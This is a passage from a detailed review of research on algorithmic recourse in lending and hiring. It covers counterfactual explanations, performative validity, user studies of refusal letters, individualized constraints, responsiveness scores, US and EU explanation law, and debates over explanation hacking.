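On the skill data, the first two methods recommended polishing GitHub profiles, for instance by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). Everyone who did this was accepted, but no one became qualified. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or gain experience, at about a hundred times the cost of causal recourse. That ratio depends on the cost weights the researchers chose, which treat one step up in education or one unit of experience as equal to 50,000 commits.

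The refitted models were trained on the same data as the original and were about as accurate. König and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance, but this overstates their results. About two thirds to three quarters of that advice still led to acceptance on the skill data. On simulated Covid data, nearly all the individual advice did, although it improved almost nobody's health.

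To use this method, a lender would need to know what causes repayment and how the features affect one another. It would also withhold easier options from applicants who only want the loan. König and colleagues reply that an accurate classifier will keep approving applicants who have really become more likely to repay, whereas a lender that promises to accept gaming commits itself to wrong decisions. They acknowledge that gaming a predictor may be justified if the predictor does something morally questionable.

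### When many people follow the same advice

Refitting a model on the same data is a mild test, because advice can change the data. If a company tells rejected programmers to make more commits, many will use a tool that generates them automatically. Commits then stop indicating skill, and a model retrained on the new applicants will give them less weight. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call a method *performatively valid* if everyone the original model would accept after following the method's advice would also be accepted by the best possible retrained model, whatever the mix of old and new data.

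They prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The advice may involve changing an effect of the outcome, as with commits. Or an effect of the outcome may influence who gets the advice or what it recommends, even if the advice involves changing only causes.

The paper constructs an example of the second problem, which is harder to see. Half the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unrecorded trait, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their value exceeds 0.45, and the rest are qualified if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

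The rejected people all have a trait value of 0.55 or less. If they all get degrees, their records look the same as any other graduate's, but only the 18% with a trait value above 0.45 become qualified. Once these new graduates make up 20% of the training data, the share of graduates who are qualified drops to 43%. The retrained model then rejects every graduate, including those who had a degree from the start.

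The case shows that restricting advice to causes is not always enough. It is less of a problem for improvement-focused advice, which would not recommend a degree that qualifies only 18% of the people who get it unless the target success rate were set very low.

According to König and colleagues, advice that avoids effects is performatively valid in two cases. In the first, the unrecorded influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before people reapply. In the second, those influences stay the same, and the equations have a form that reveals their combined influence equally well before and after the action. Linear equations with added noise have this form. The degree example doesn't, because GitHub activity stops revealing the trait once a person has a degree.

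In simulations with five types of equation, and in a model fitted to college admissions data, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse lost much of their validity after retraining. On the admissions data, where the target was first-year grades, their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. Acceptance under improvement-focused advice did not change in any setting, including some that the proofs don't cover. The researchers made effects always easier to change than causes, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse chose effects every time. A lender whose applicants found causes easier to change would see a smaller drop in acceptance.

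A lender could rule out both problems by dropping every effect of repayment from its model and its advice, again provided there are no hidden common causes. But effects are often among the best predictors, so the model might become much less accurate.

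## Studies with people and constraints that differ between individuals

Researchers who simulate recourse usually assume that applicants understand the advice and follow it in full. Parts of this assumption have been tested on people, mostly with hypothetical refusals. Such experiments can show whether people understand an explanation, like it or plan well with it, but not whether refused borrowers later get credit. To find that out, a lender would have to randomly assign different explanations to refused applicants and record who reapplied, who was approved and who repaid.

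### Reactions to a refusal letter

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had each refused them a home loan. One letter gave no reason. Two letters named a cause, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The remaining two gave advice, telling the applicant that they would have a higher chance next time if they earned 10% more or asked for 10% less. Everyone read all five letters in random order and rated each on scales from 1 to 5:

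| Average rating | No reason | Cause named | Advice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of acting on the letter | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Quality of the explanation | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Appeal of the bank | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

Most of the improvement came from giving any reason. Naming a cause raised the fairness rating by 0.89, and advice added another 0.32. The second gain may not be due to the advice itself, because the letters with advice also revealed more about how the model works. The comparison is also flawed because one of the letters that named a cause mistakenly mentioned the bank balance instead of the loan amount, so the two pairs of letters cover different features.

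Participants thought borrowing less would be easier than earning more (3.94 against 3.55), but they liked the bank less when it suggested a smaller loan (3.00 against 3.20). Langer and Valera suggest that participants had imagined needing the full amount. A change can be within someone's power and still defeat the purpose of applying. None of the letters included an impossible change, such as getting younger, so the study doesn't show how people react to one.

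### Planning a second application

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, measured what people do with an explanation. Online participants played career counsellors for students whom an employer had refused an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course would add one star. The counsellor could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. The student had to qualify as soon as possible because they were at risk of eviction. Participants earned a bonus for plans that worked, and a larger one for plans that worked sooner.

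The employer's feedback was either a counterfactual, showing a set of star ratings that would have been enough, or *reason codes*, a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the lists lenders already use. In some tasks, a student who followed the feedback directly could reapply after two semesters. In others, following it took three semesters, although different courses would have worked in two. The timetable represents any constraint in a person's life that the model and the explanation don't include.

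The researchers ran three experiments with 100, 100 and 102 participants, each comparing reason codes with one alternative. Each cell gives the result for the alternative first and the result for reason codes second. The semesters are averages over successful plans only, so they run from 2 to 3:

| Alternative | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, feedback fits the timetable | Semesters, feedback conflicts with it |
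|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the success rate. When it conflicted with the timetable, it also led to much slower plans (effect size $r$ = 0.61; researchers usually call 0.5 large). Successful plans then averaged 2.90 semesters, so only about one in ten took two semesters, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. Most participants took the courses that the counterfactual implied. Participants given reason codes more often moved on to the next skill on the list when courses in the top one came too late.

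Showing participants two counterfactuals raised their success rate by 16 percentage points. Their plans were also faster when one of the two fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither fitted, participants still tended to follow one of them, and one participant wrote that delay was unavoidable, although a faster route existed.

Whether two counterfactuals are better than reason codes therefore depends on how much delay matters. If the overall success rates also held for the conflicting timetables, two counterfactuals would get 88 of 100 students accepted, about 4 of them within two semesters. Reason codes would get 72 accepted, about 46 of them within two semesters.

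The design favoured reason codes in two ways. The researchers chose the conflicting timetables so that the counterfactuals would be slow to follow, so the study shows that such harm can occur but not how often. They also ranked the skills by their weights in the model, which told participants where an extra star was worth most. A list ranked by what had counted most against the applicant would be less useful for planning. The participants were also not the people refused, and *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) found that people's ratings of explanations depend heavily on their role.

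In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative over reason codes, even when the alternative was a single counterfactual, which had often slowed their plans. They liked having exact numbers. A lender that chose its explanations by asking customers what they prefer could therefore pick a format that leads to worse plans.

### Ranges instead of exact targets

An applicant given a counterfactual with exact numbers can't tell from it whether they will be approved if they get close to those numbers but don't match them. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared these single points with ranges in which the model approves every combination of values. In the loan example with a threshold of 8, a point might be an income of 4 with card use of 0, and a range might be an income between 5 and 6 with card use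 between 0 and 1. An applicant who reaches 5.5 and 0.5 can see from the range that the model will approve them.

The researchers randomly assigned 252 US adults to see either points or ranges, presented as a table of numbers, as sentences or as a diagram. The participants read explanations for 12 refused loan applications. For each one, they had to identify which change would help most, predict the decision on a new application, or name the feature of an approved application that left the least room for change.

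| Measure | Points | Ranges | Variation explained (partial $\eta^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

The last column gives the share of variation between participants explained by whether they saw points or ranges, after accounting for the other factors. These effects are large, but ranges also contain more information. Someone given a range can often see directly whether a new application qualifies, instead of guessing whether it is close enough to a single point. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the extra information, but not that ranges make the same information easier to understand.

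Whether people saw diagrams or sentences had no detectable effect on the number of correct answers, but those who saw diagrams finished in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes for those who saw sentences.

In their written comments, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why particular values would change the model's decision. Some explanations included advice to request a larger loan. An applicant can do that, so the suggestion passes an actionability check, but participants called such advice illogical, and a few suspected that the lender was predatory. People may ignore a feasible suggestion if they can't see why it would help.

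A range can still ask for an impossible change, such as several more years of account history.

### When a feature is changeable only for some people

Most studies apply the same constraints to everyone. Researchers label income as changeable because many people can earn more, but a carer may be unable to work longer hours. Langer and Valera cite earlier work in which participants found it impolite to tell applicants to raise their income by changing jobs.

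In the loan example, a carer whose income cannot rise still has recourse at a threshold of 8, because paying off the cards is enough. At a threshold of 10, applicants also need the full rise in income, so the carer cannot change the prediction. An audit that used the same action set for everyone would wrongly count the carer as having recourse.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, build such differences into the search. Each person $u$ has their own action set $A_u(x)$, which is part of the shared set $A(x)$, and their own cost function:

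$$\min_a\ \sum_i w_{u,i}\,\mathrm{cost}(a_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=\text{approve},\quad a\in A_u(x)\subseteq A(x)$$

Here $x'$ includes the action's side effects on other features. The action set represents *hard limits*, the features this person cannot change at all, and the weights $w_{u,i}$ represent preferences among the remaining features. Before the method generates any suggestion, people mark the features they cannot change, then rank the others by difficulty or give each a difficulty score.

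Budde and colleagues tested the effect of strictly limiting which features a person can change, using simulated loan applicants modelled on the German Credit dataset. In the shared setting, all applicants could change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers then restricted each person to a random selection of these four features. They compared two methods. One searched a grid of possible actions using the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results, meaning those at least as likely, under a model of the data, as the person's current features. The other, iCARMA, is a neural network that learns to produce suggestions quickly, with a penalty for implausible results.

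| Features each person can change | Grid search: valid (all plausible) | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

iCARMA seems to cope much better with hard limits, but only if plausibility doesn't matter. With two changeable features, at most 48.1% of people can have received a suggestion that was both valid and plausible, slightly fewer than with the grid search. The definition of plausibility is demanding, because it rejects any move from a very common profile to a slightly less common one. Budde and colleagues therefore repeated the grid search without it. More people got a valid suggestion, but the share still fell as the limits tightened.

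When the number of changeable features fell from four to one, the average cost of the grid search's suggestions rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, but this average excludes the many people who no longer got a valid suggestion.

On Give Me Some Credit, where the true causal equations are unknown, random hard limits reduced iCARMA's validity from 88.0% to 75.3%. The researchers invented the limits in both datasets. Real limits probably depend on people's circumstances. Applicants whom a lender refuses for low income may often be unable to raise it, so the losses could be larger than in the simulation. Since tighter limits can only remove actions, an audit that uses one action set for everyone will miss some people who can't change their predictions, unless its shared constraints are already too strict.

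Shared action sets can also hide differences between groups. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, independently of applicants' finances. Each applicant could change two features, which were income and savings for most white applicants and the loan's amount and duration for most others. Non-white applicants then received more demanding and less plausible suggestions. Because the researchers built this difference into the simulation, it is not evidence about real borrowers, but it shows that a fairness audit can miss a disadvantage if it assumes that everyone has the same options.

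### Asking people what they can change

Rankings have a much milder effect than hard limits because they don't remove any actions. Suppose weights run from 1 to 7 and a person ranks four features from easiest to hardest to change. The simplest method gives them weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The search then penalizes changes to the hardest feature most, but it can still suggest them.

In the simulation, the grid search found valid suggestions for 95.9% of people with or without rankings. Using rankings reduced the share of people whose suggestions included changing their hardest feature from 61% to 44%. For iCARMA, rankings reduced that share from 85% to 3%, but they also reduced the share of plausible suggestions from 89% to 53%.

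If the feature that someone ranks last is one they cannot change, the 44% are people who received useless advice. An interface that collects only rankings would count them as successes, so the interface has to ask separately what a person cannot do and what they would rather not do. The home-loan experiment shows why this is difficult. Participants knew they could ask for less money but disliked the idea, and an applicant who marks the loan amount as unchangeable for that reason may rule out their only route to approval.

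Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer honestly, because false answers would only get them worse advice. They acknowledge that people might answer less honestly if reporting more constraints entitled them to outside help, such as public support for those without recourse.

Other systems collect people's preferences after showing them some suggestions. Upadhyay and colleagues describe GAM Coach, which lets people state acceptable ranges and how hard each feature is to change, then revises its plans. In user studies, participants preferred these personalised plans to the default ones. The method works only for linear models or linear approximations, and it treats features as independent.

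Control over how counterfactuals are generated can also burden users. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 students 30 minutes to generate counterfactuals and work out from them how a model used five features, labelled only A to E. One group could weight or exclude features. The software varied these settings at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third. The groups did not differ in measured understanding or satisfaction. Those in control reported the most mental demand and frustration, and those with fixed settings thought they understood the model best.

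With about 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The main reason to exclude a feature is that a person's circumstances prevent them from changing it, but nobody has such circumstances for "feature C". The study therefore can't show whether applicants who state their limits get plans they can use.

### People who carry out part of a suggestion

An applicant may pay off only two of the four credit cards a lender listed because they cannot afford more, or hope that a raise of 800 dollars is enough when the lender suggested 1,000. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) models applicants who complete part of a suggestion, reapply, and get a new suggestion if the lender refuses them again. It examines whether they make more changes in total than if they had followed the first suggestion completely.

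If the method always returns the closest counterfactual, they don't. Suppose a person at $x$ moves part of the way towards the closest approved point $x^*$ and stops at $w$. With a distance that adds up the changes in each feature, every step they took brought them closer to $x^*$ by its full length. It can't have brought them closer to any other approved point $x'$ by more than that:

$$d(w,x^*)=d(x,x^*)-d(x,w)\ \le\ d(x,x')-d(x,w)\ \le\ d(w,x')$$

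So $x^*$ is still the closest, and the change already made reduces the remaining distance to it by the full amount of that change. The argument also holds with immutable and one-way features, since a permitted step towards $x^*$ keeps $x^*$ reachable and adds no new options. In the loan example at threshold 8, an applicant who is told to clear their cards might cut card use from 5 to 2 and still be refused with a score of 6. They can then pay off the rest or raise their income by 2. Either way, their changes total five units, the same as in the original suggestion.

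Methods that don't reliably find the closest point offer no such protection. Zhou gives an example in which a model approves people with savings of 10,000 dollars and debts of 1,000, and people with savings of 40,000 and debts of 4,000. For someone with 20,000 in savings and 2,000 in debt, a gradient search returns the higher pair as the target. They get halfway, to 30,000 and 3,000, and reapply. The search then returns the lower pair, and getting halfway to that puts them back where they began, so they could go back and forth forever.

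Zhou also simulated this process on Adult Income and German Credit with three search methods from DiCE. Nearly all people got the desired decision within 30 rounds, unless they completed only a tenth of each suggestion. On Adult Income, two of the methods increased the total effort by up to 80% when people picked at random among 20 suggestions and completed 30% or 50% of each. On German Credit, the same two methods required less effort when people took smaller steps, because the methods' suggestions went further than necessary and people who stopped early could still qualify.

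These figures are for simulated people, some of whom carry out parts of changes that no real person could make. For example, one published suggestion would have a German Credit applicant reduce the time they have lived at their current home from four years to three. But advice can be contradictory even without such errors. As long as the model stays the same, a lender can avoid this without a better search method by repeating its original feasible suggestion each time the person reapplies, so that every partial step counts towards the same target.

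## What refused applicants are told and what explanations are for

A refused applicant in the United States usually gets a short list of reasons, not a counterfactual, and has to work out from it what to do next. Researchers disagree about what the list should contain, because the duty to give reasons serves purposes besides recourse.

### What the law requires

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B puts into practice, requires lenders to give the people they refuse a list of "principal reasons". Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe three uses for these reasons. They can reveal that a protected characteristic influenced the decision, that the lender relied on wrong information, or how the applicant could get approved next time. (This is a different study from *Responsiveness Verification*, which has the same lead author.)

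Neither the act nor the regulation requires a reason to be something the applicant can change. Regulation B's sample notice has long listed bankruptcy and past delinquency among the reasons a lender can tick, and the regulation's official commentary has long allowed a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to information about the logic behind fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. It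 suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court did not require the change to be possible, so telling applicants they would have been accepted if they were ten years younger would fit the description.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't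 already provide it. Article 86 doesn't require the main elements to be things the person can change.

A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is outside that group, so these dates do not determine when applicants can rely on it.

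### How lenders choose the reasons

According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically give each feature an importance score and list the features with the highest scores. US guidance recommends listing no more than four. Two common scoring methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between the model's score for an applicant and its average score into one contribution per feature. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the applicant and uses the simple model's weights as importance scores.

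For a linear model, the SHAP contribution of feature $j$ is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average, $w_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$. Take the loan applicant from the earlier example, who scores 3. The table compares them with the average of all applicants, who score 15, and with the average of applicants who only just got approved at a threshold of 8. (Both averages are invented.)

| Feature | This applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Just-approved applicants | Contribution |
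|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | 3 | 7 | −8 | 4 | −2 |
| Income | 4 | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Card use | 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −3 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | +1 |

The principal reason for refusing this applicant is a short account history if the lender compares them with all applicants, and card use if it compares them with those who were only just approved. The applicant can change their card use but not the length of their account history. Regulation B's commentary has long allowed either comparison, so two lenders with the same model could give this applicant different principal reasons for the same refusal.

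Neither ranking shows which changes would work. Income appears in both, but the largest possible rise adds only 2 points when the applicant needs 5. Paying off the cards is enough, even though card use accounts for only 2 of the 12 points that separate this applicant from the average.

With more complex models, importance scores can even mislead people about whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the prediction. Günther and colleagues show a heart-disease model for which the SHAP contribution of age rises with age among similar patients. The model would predict a lower risk for one of these patients if they were older, but a doctor might conclude the opposite from a plot of age's contribution. The plot leaves out the contributions of the other features, which can also change with the patient's age.

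### Scoring features by whether changing them works

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by their *responsiveness score*, which is the share of permitted changes to a feature that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ contains every action that directly changes only feature $j$, including any side effects of that change, such as the rise in age that comes with a longer account history.

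The worked example has three features: number of loans, whether the applicant has a guarantor, and age. The model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor.

| Feature | Permitted change | Decision | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3 to 2 | approve | 2/3 |
| | 3 to 1 | refuse | |
| | 3 to 0 | approve | |
| Guarantor | none to one | approve | 1 |
| Age | no change possible | – | 0 |

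A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first, then the number of loans, and leave out age. The order is useful because a list of reasons doesn't tell people how much to change. An applicant who gets a guarantor will succeed, but one who tries to reduce the number of loans might pay off two and still be refused.

For the loan applicant at a threshold of 8, card use can fall by one to five units and only a fall of five is enough for approval, so card use scores 1/5. Income scores 0. At thresholds of 10 and 11, every feature scores 0. The applicant can still get approved at 10 by changing income and card use together, but has no recourse at 11. Cheon and colleagues recognise that scores of 0 for every feature can mean either case. To tell which applies, a lender also has to check combinations of changes.

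The score treats every permitted change as equally likely, but applicants don't choose at random, and someone told that card use is the problem may well pay off their cards. The score also depends on the range an analyst allows, so a high score doesn't mean that a change is easy. Cheon and colleagues mention a billion as a loose upper limit for income. With that limit, a person who had to double an income of 50,000 would score more than 0.999 for income, because almost every permitted rise would be enough.

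A proposed second version of the score is meant to take difficulty into account. As printed, it adds up the difficulty of the changes that work, so a feature scores higher when its changes are harder. A lender that wanted to put easier changes first would need to give them more weight than harder ones.

### How often the listed reasons help

To simulate lenders' practice, Cheon and colleagues generated a list of up to four reasons for every person their models refused. These are the results for logistic regression, as percentages of the people refused. The last two rows follow from the published figures:

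| | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change is enough | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Several changes needed | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| No route | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| SHAP list contains no feature that works alone | 77.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| The same, with immutable features removed | 70.3 | 65.1 | 33.1 |
| *Of people for whom one change is enough:* | | | |
| SHAP list contains a feature that works | 55 | 0 | 73 |
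| The same, with immutable features removed | 72 | 47 | 92 |

LIME did worse than SHAP on HELOC, where 92.7% of its lists contained no feature that works alone.

The 77.3% failure rate for SHAP on HELOC combines two kinds of failure. For 59.0% of refused applicants, no single change is enough, so any list would fail them by this measure. Only the other 18.3 percentage points are due to SHAP's list, which left out a feature that would have worked. Removing immutable features lowers the total only to 70.3%, but that corrects more than a third of the failures a better list could have avoided.

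The filter helps most on German Credit, where only 9 of the 36 features are changeable. Without the filter, SHAP never listed a changeable feature that worked alone.

The measure also counts a list as a failure if no single change on it works alone, even when the changes would work together. At a threshold of 10, a list containing income and card use would fail, although it includes everything the loan applicant needs to change. The study doesn't report how many of the 36.8% on HELOC received a list that contained a working combination.

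Lists based on responsiveness scores include only features that can lead to approval when changed alone, so 59.0% of refused HELOC applicants would get no list. For people who need to change several features, Cheon and colleagues propose a warning that the features don't work independently. For people who can't change their prediction, they suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation and notify the developers or regulators. But US lenders must give reasons to everyone they refuse, and people with no other way to get approved may have the most need to challenge the decision.

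### Two audits that disagree

Cheon and colleagues report that 53.1% of applicants refused by an XGBoost model on the HELOC dataset have no route to approval, while Kothari and colleagues reported 22.3%. Their figures for logistic regression and random forests match to the decimal on all three datasets. The two studies therefore probably used the same data and constraints, and the difference probably comes from the XGBoost models.

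The models' AUCs support this. Cheon and colleagues' XGBoost model scored 0.859 on its training data and 0.785 on test data, while the earlier one scored 0.772 and 0.788. Cheon and colleagues' model fitted its training data much more closely but predicted new cases about equally well. The earlier model had almost the same AUCs and share of fixed predictions as logistic regression, so it may have behaved much like a linear model. If this explanation is right, two XGBoost models with similar test performance can differ by 31 percentage points in the share of refused people they leave without recourse.

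On all three datasets, Kothari and colleagues report the same AUCs for random forests that Cheon and colleagues report for XGBoost. One of the papers may have mislabelled its models, and neither explains the discrepancy.

This affects the advice on choosing a model. Kothari and colleagues recommended XGBoost over a random forest on HELOC because it left fewer people without a route, but in the later study XGBoost leaves more (53.1% against 31.3%). On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest that left only 0.2% of refused people without a route had a test AUC of 0.793 in the earlier table and 0.835 in the later one. If the later figure is correct, a lender that chose this forest over logistic regression would lose only about 0.01 of AUC, not 0.05.

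The later study also reports how many people each model refuses, so the models can be compared by the share of all applicants they leave with no route to approval. On HELOC, that share is 12.5% for logistic regression, 18.2% for the random forest and 30.3% for XGBoost.

### Advice without an amount or a direction

Even a list of features that work can mislead an applicant if it doesn't state how far or in which direction to change them. Cheon and colleagues tested this on 23,459 people refused by an XGBoost model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, this time keeping income and card use continuous.

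One applicant was using 99% of their credit limit. The model would approve them if they cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not if they stopped at 55%. Another earned 4,100 a month. If only their income changed, it would have to fall by at least 581 for the model to approve them. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that would lead to approval if the applicant moved it far enough in the direction most people would expect, and no list consisted entirely of such features.

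(Details of the sampling are unclear. The printed range for card use extends to 50,708 times the credit limit, and 500 uniform draws from it would almost never land below 50.4% of the limit. The researchers presumably drew from a narrower range.)

Part of the problem is the model. Its AUC was 0.937 on the training data but 0.830 on test data, which suggests that it had learned accidental patterns. A lender could avoid such reversals by using a linear classifier, or by giving exact thresholds for any listed feature that doesn't behave as people expect.

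Günther and colleagues propose explanations, called *explanation cards*, that also state how far the applicant's data can vary before a suggestion stops working. Suppose a bank tells a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she can save $5,000 a year, she will reapply at 34. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the bank suggested won't hurt her application.

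On one sample card, an applicant refused by a decision tree trained on a corrected version of German Credit is advised to open a savings account and save 100 marks. Any larger amount also works, according to the card, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Someone who opened both accounts at once, as a new customer might, could be refused again. The card also carries a warning that a change of job or in the number of dependents may alter the decision.

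Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual provides reliable information about the model only if it comes with such a region, either around the suggested data or around the applicant's own. The region can be tiny, but then the card at least shows the applicant how little room they have. The researchers leave to future work whether people misread these cards less often than ordinary explanations.

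### Why show a change nobody can make?

Wachter and colleagues (2017) gave counterfactual explanations three aims: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a different result. They treated a single explanation as able to serve all three. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that the aims can require different explanations.

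In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger, or that it would have approved the applicant with 50,000 dollars less debt and 20,000 dollars more annual income. The second explanation gives the applicant something to work on but leaves out the main reason for the refusal. Although the applicant can't become younger, the first explanation gives them grounds to ask whether the bank may lawfully use age this way.

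A search that holds protected characteristics fixed can't produce evidence that a model depends on them. It would have ruled out the law-school counterfactual that exposed a model's dependence on race.

Cheon and colleagues print two lists for one applicant whom their XGBoost model refused on Give Me Some Credit:

| Rank | SHAP | Responsiveness scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | History of late payment | Multiple credit lines |
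| 2 | Card use | Monthly income |
| 3 | Age | – |
| 4 | Number of dependents | – |

The responsiveness list is clearly better for reapplying, because changing either of its two features would get this person approved, while changing any single feature on the SHAP list would not. But only the SHAP list shows that age and number of dependents were among the features that mattered most to the decision.

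An explanation that names an impossible change can also help applicants find errors in their files. An applicant can't add 2.5 years to their account history, but the lender's file may be missing an account opened 2.5 years before the oldest one it lists. For the loan applicant at a threshold of 8, correcting that omission would be enough for approval. Similarly, an applicant can't undo a real late payment but can have one removed if it belongs to someone else.

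An action set covers changes people can make in their lives, not corrections to the lender's records. A prediction that no action in the set can change may therefore still change when an error is corrected. At a threshold of 11, the loan applicant has no recourse, but adding four years of history missing from the record would bring the score to exactly 11.

A counterfactual that changes only age shows that the model uses age, but it doesn't prove that the lender broke the law. Even if no counterfactual changes race, the model may still treat people differently by race through features that act as proxies.

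### Should recourse come first?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, question how useful either kind of explanation is for planning. They identify several assumptions behind such explanations:

- Each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to put changes in different features on a common scale.
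- The features matter only for the decision at hand. In reality, a student who leaves university to earn more may improve a loan application and damage the rest of their plans.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in a consistent direction, and makes only yes-or-no decisions.

Some of these assumptions fail in practice. For example, one model would approve an applicant at 66% card use but refuse them at 55%, so its decisions do not move in a consistent direction as card use falls. Barocas and colleagues also point out the paradox that explanations are supposed to respect a person's freedom to choose, but a lender would have to collect a great deal of information about someone's life to give them advice that suits it.

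Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that lenders should first aim to help people understand the decision. They reject the view that explanations offering recourse are ethically preferable to those that don't.

One of their arguments is about responsibility. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials in breach of safety rules. It would be absurd for the landlord to tell tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and put fountains there instead. The explanation is true, and tenants could follow it in their next home, but it turns the landlord's failure into a task for the tenants. Advice to pay off debt can similarly draw attention away from a model that discriminates.

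The comparison is convincing where the lender may have done something wrong. It is weaker when the refusal is based on high card debt, which may be a fair reason to refuse a loan, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant. But an applicant who sees only the advice cannot tell whether the refusal was fair.

A lender can also search for an explanation that suits its interests, because a complex model can have thousands of valid counterfactuals for one person. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this *explanation hacking*, by analogy with researchers who try many analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. In the loan example, a lender that didn't want to discuss account history could always point to the cards. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers publish in advance the rules for choosing an explanation, and then follow them.

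Their alternative has the same problem. It requires lenders to identify the core reasons for a decision but includes no worked-out method for doing so. The ranking of reasons for the loan applicant changed with the comparison group, so a lender could choose the group that produced the most convenient reason. Publishing the rules in advance would limit this too.

Defenders of recourse argue that it helps people plan. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), who argue in *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* that people need reliable knowledge of how to reach their goals, and that someone with recourse can reverse decisions in a range of circumstances. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that understanding a decision also helps people plan, even if they learn only that an option is closed. That is a good reason to tell people when they cannot change a prediction,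 but people who can still change it need to know how, and they may not learn this from the main reason for the refusal.

Kothari and colleagues defend access on the broader grounds of equality of opportunity, arguing that society may want to keep credit and jobs open to people even when doing so has drawbacks. This supports building models that give people recourse, but it doesn't settle whether a refusal letter should start with advice or with reasons.

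A more practical defence is that other tools can serve the other aims. Cheon and colleagues note that regulators can audit models for discrimination and developers can train less discriminatory ones. An audit can compare thousands of decisions, so it has a much better chance of finding a pattern than an applicant with one letter. But it won't find a mistake in one person's file, and applicants can't count on anyone having audited the model used to refuse them.

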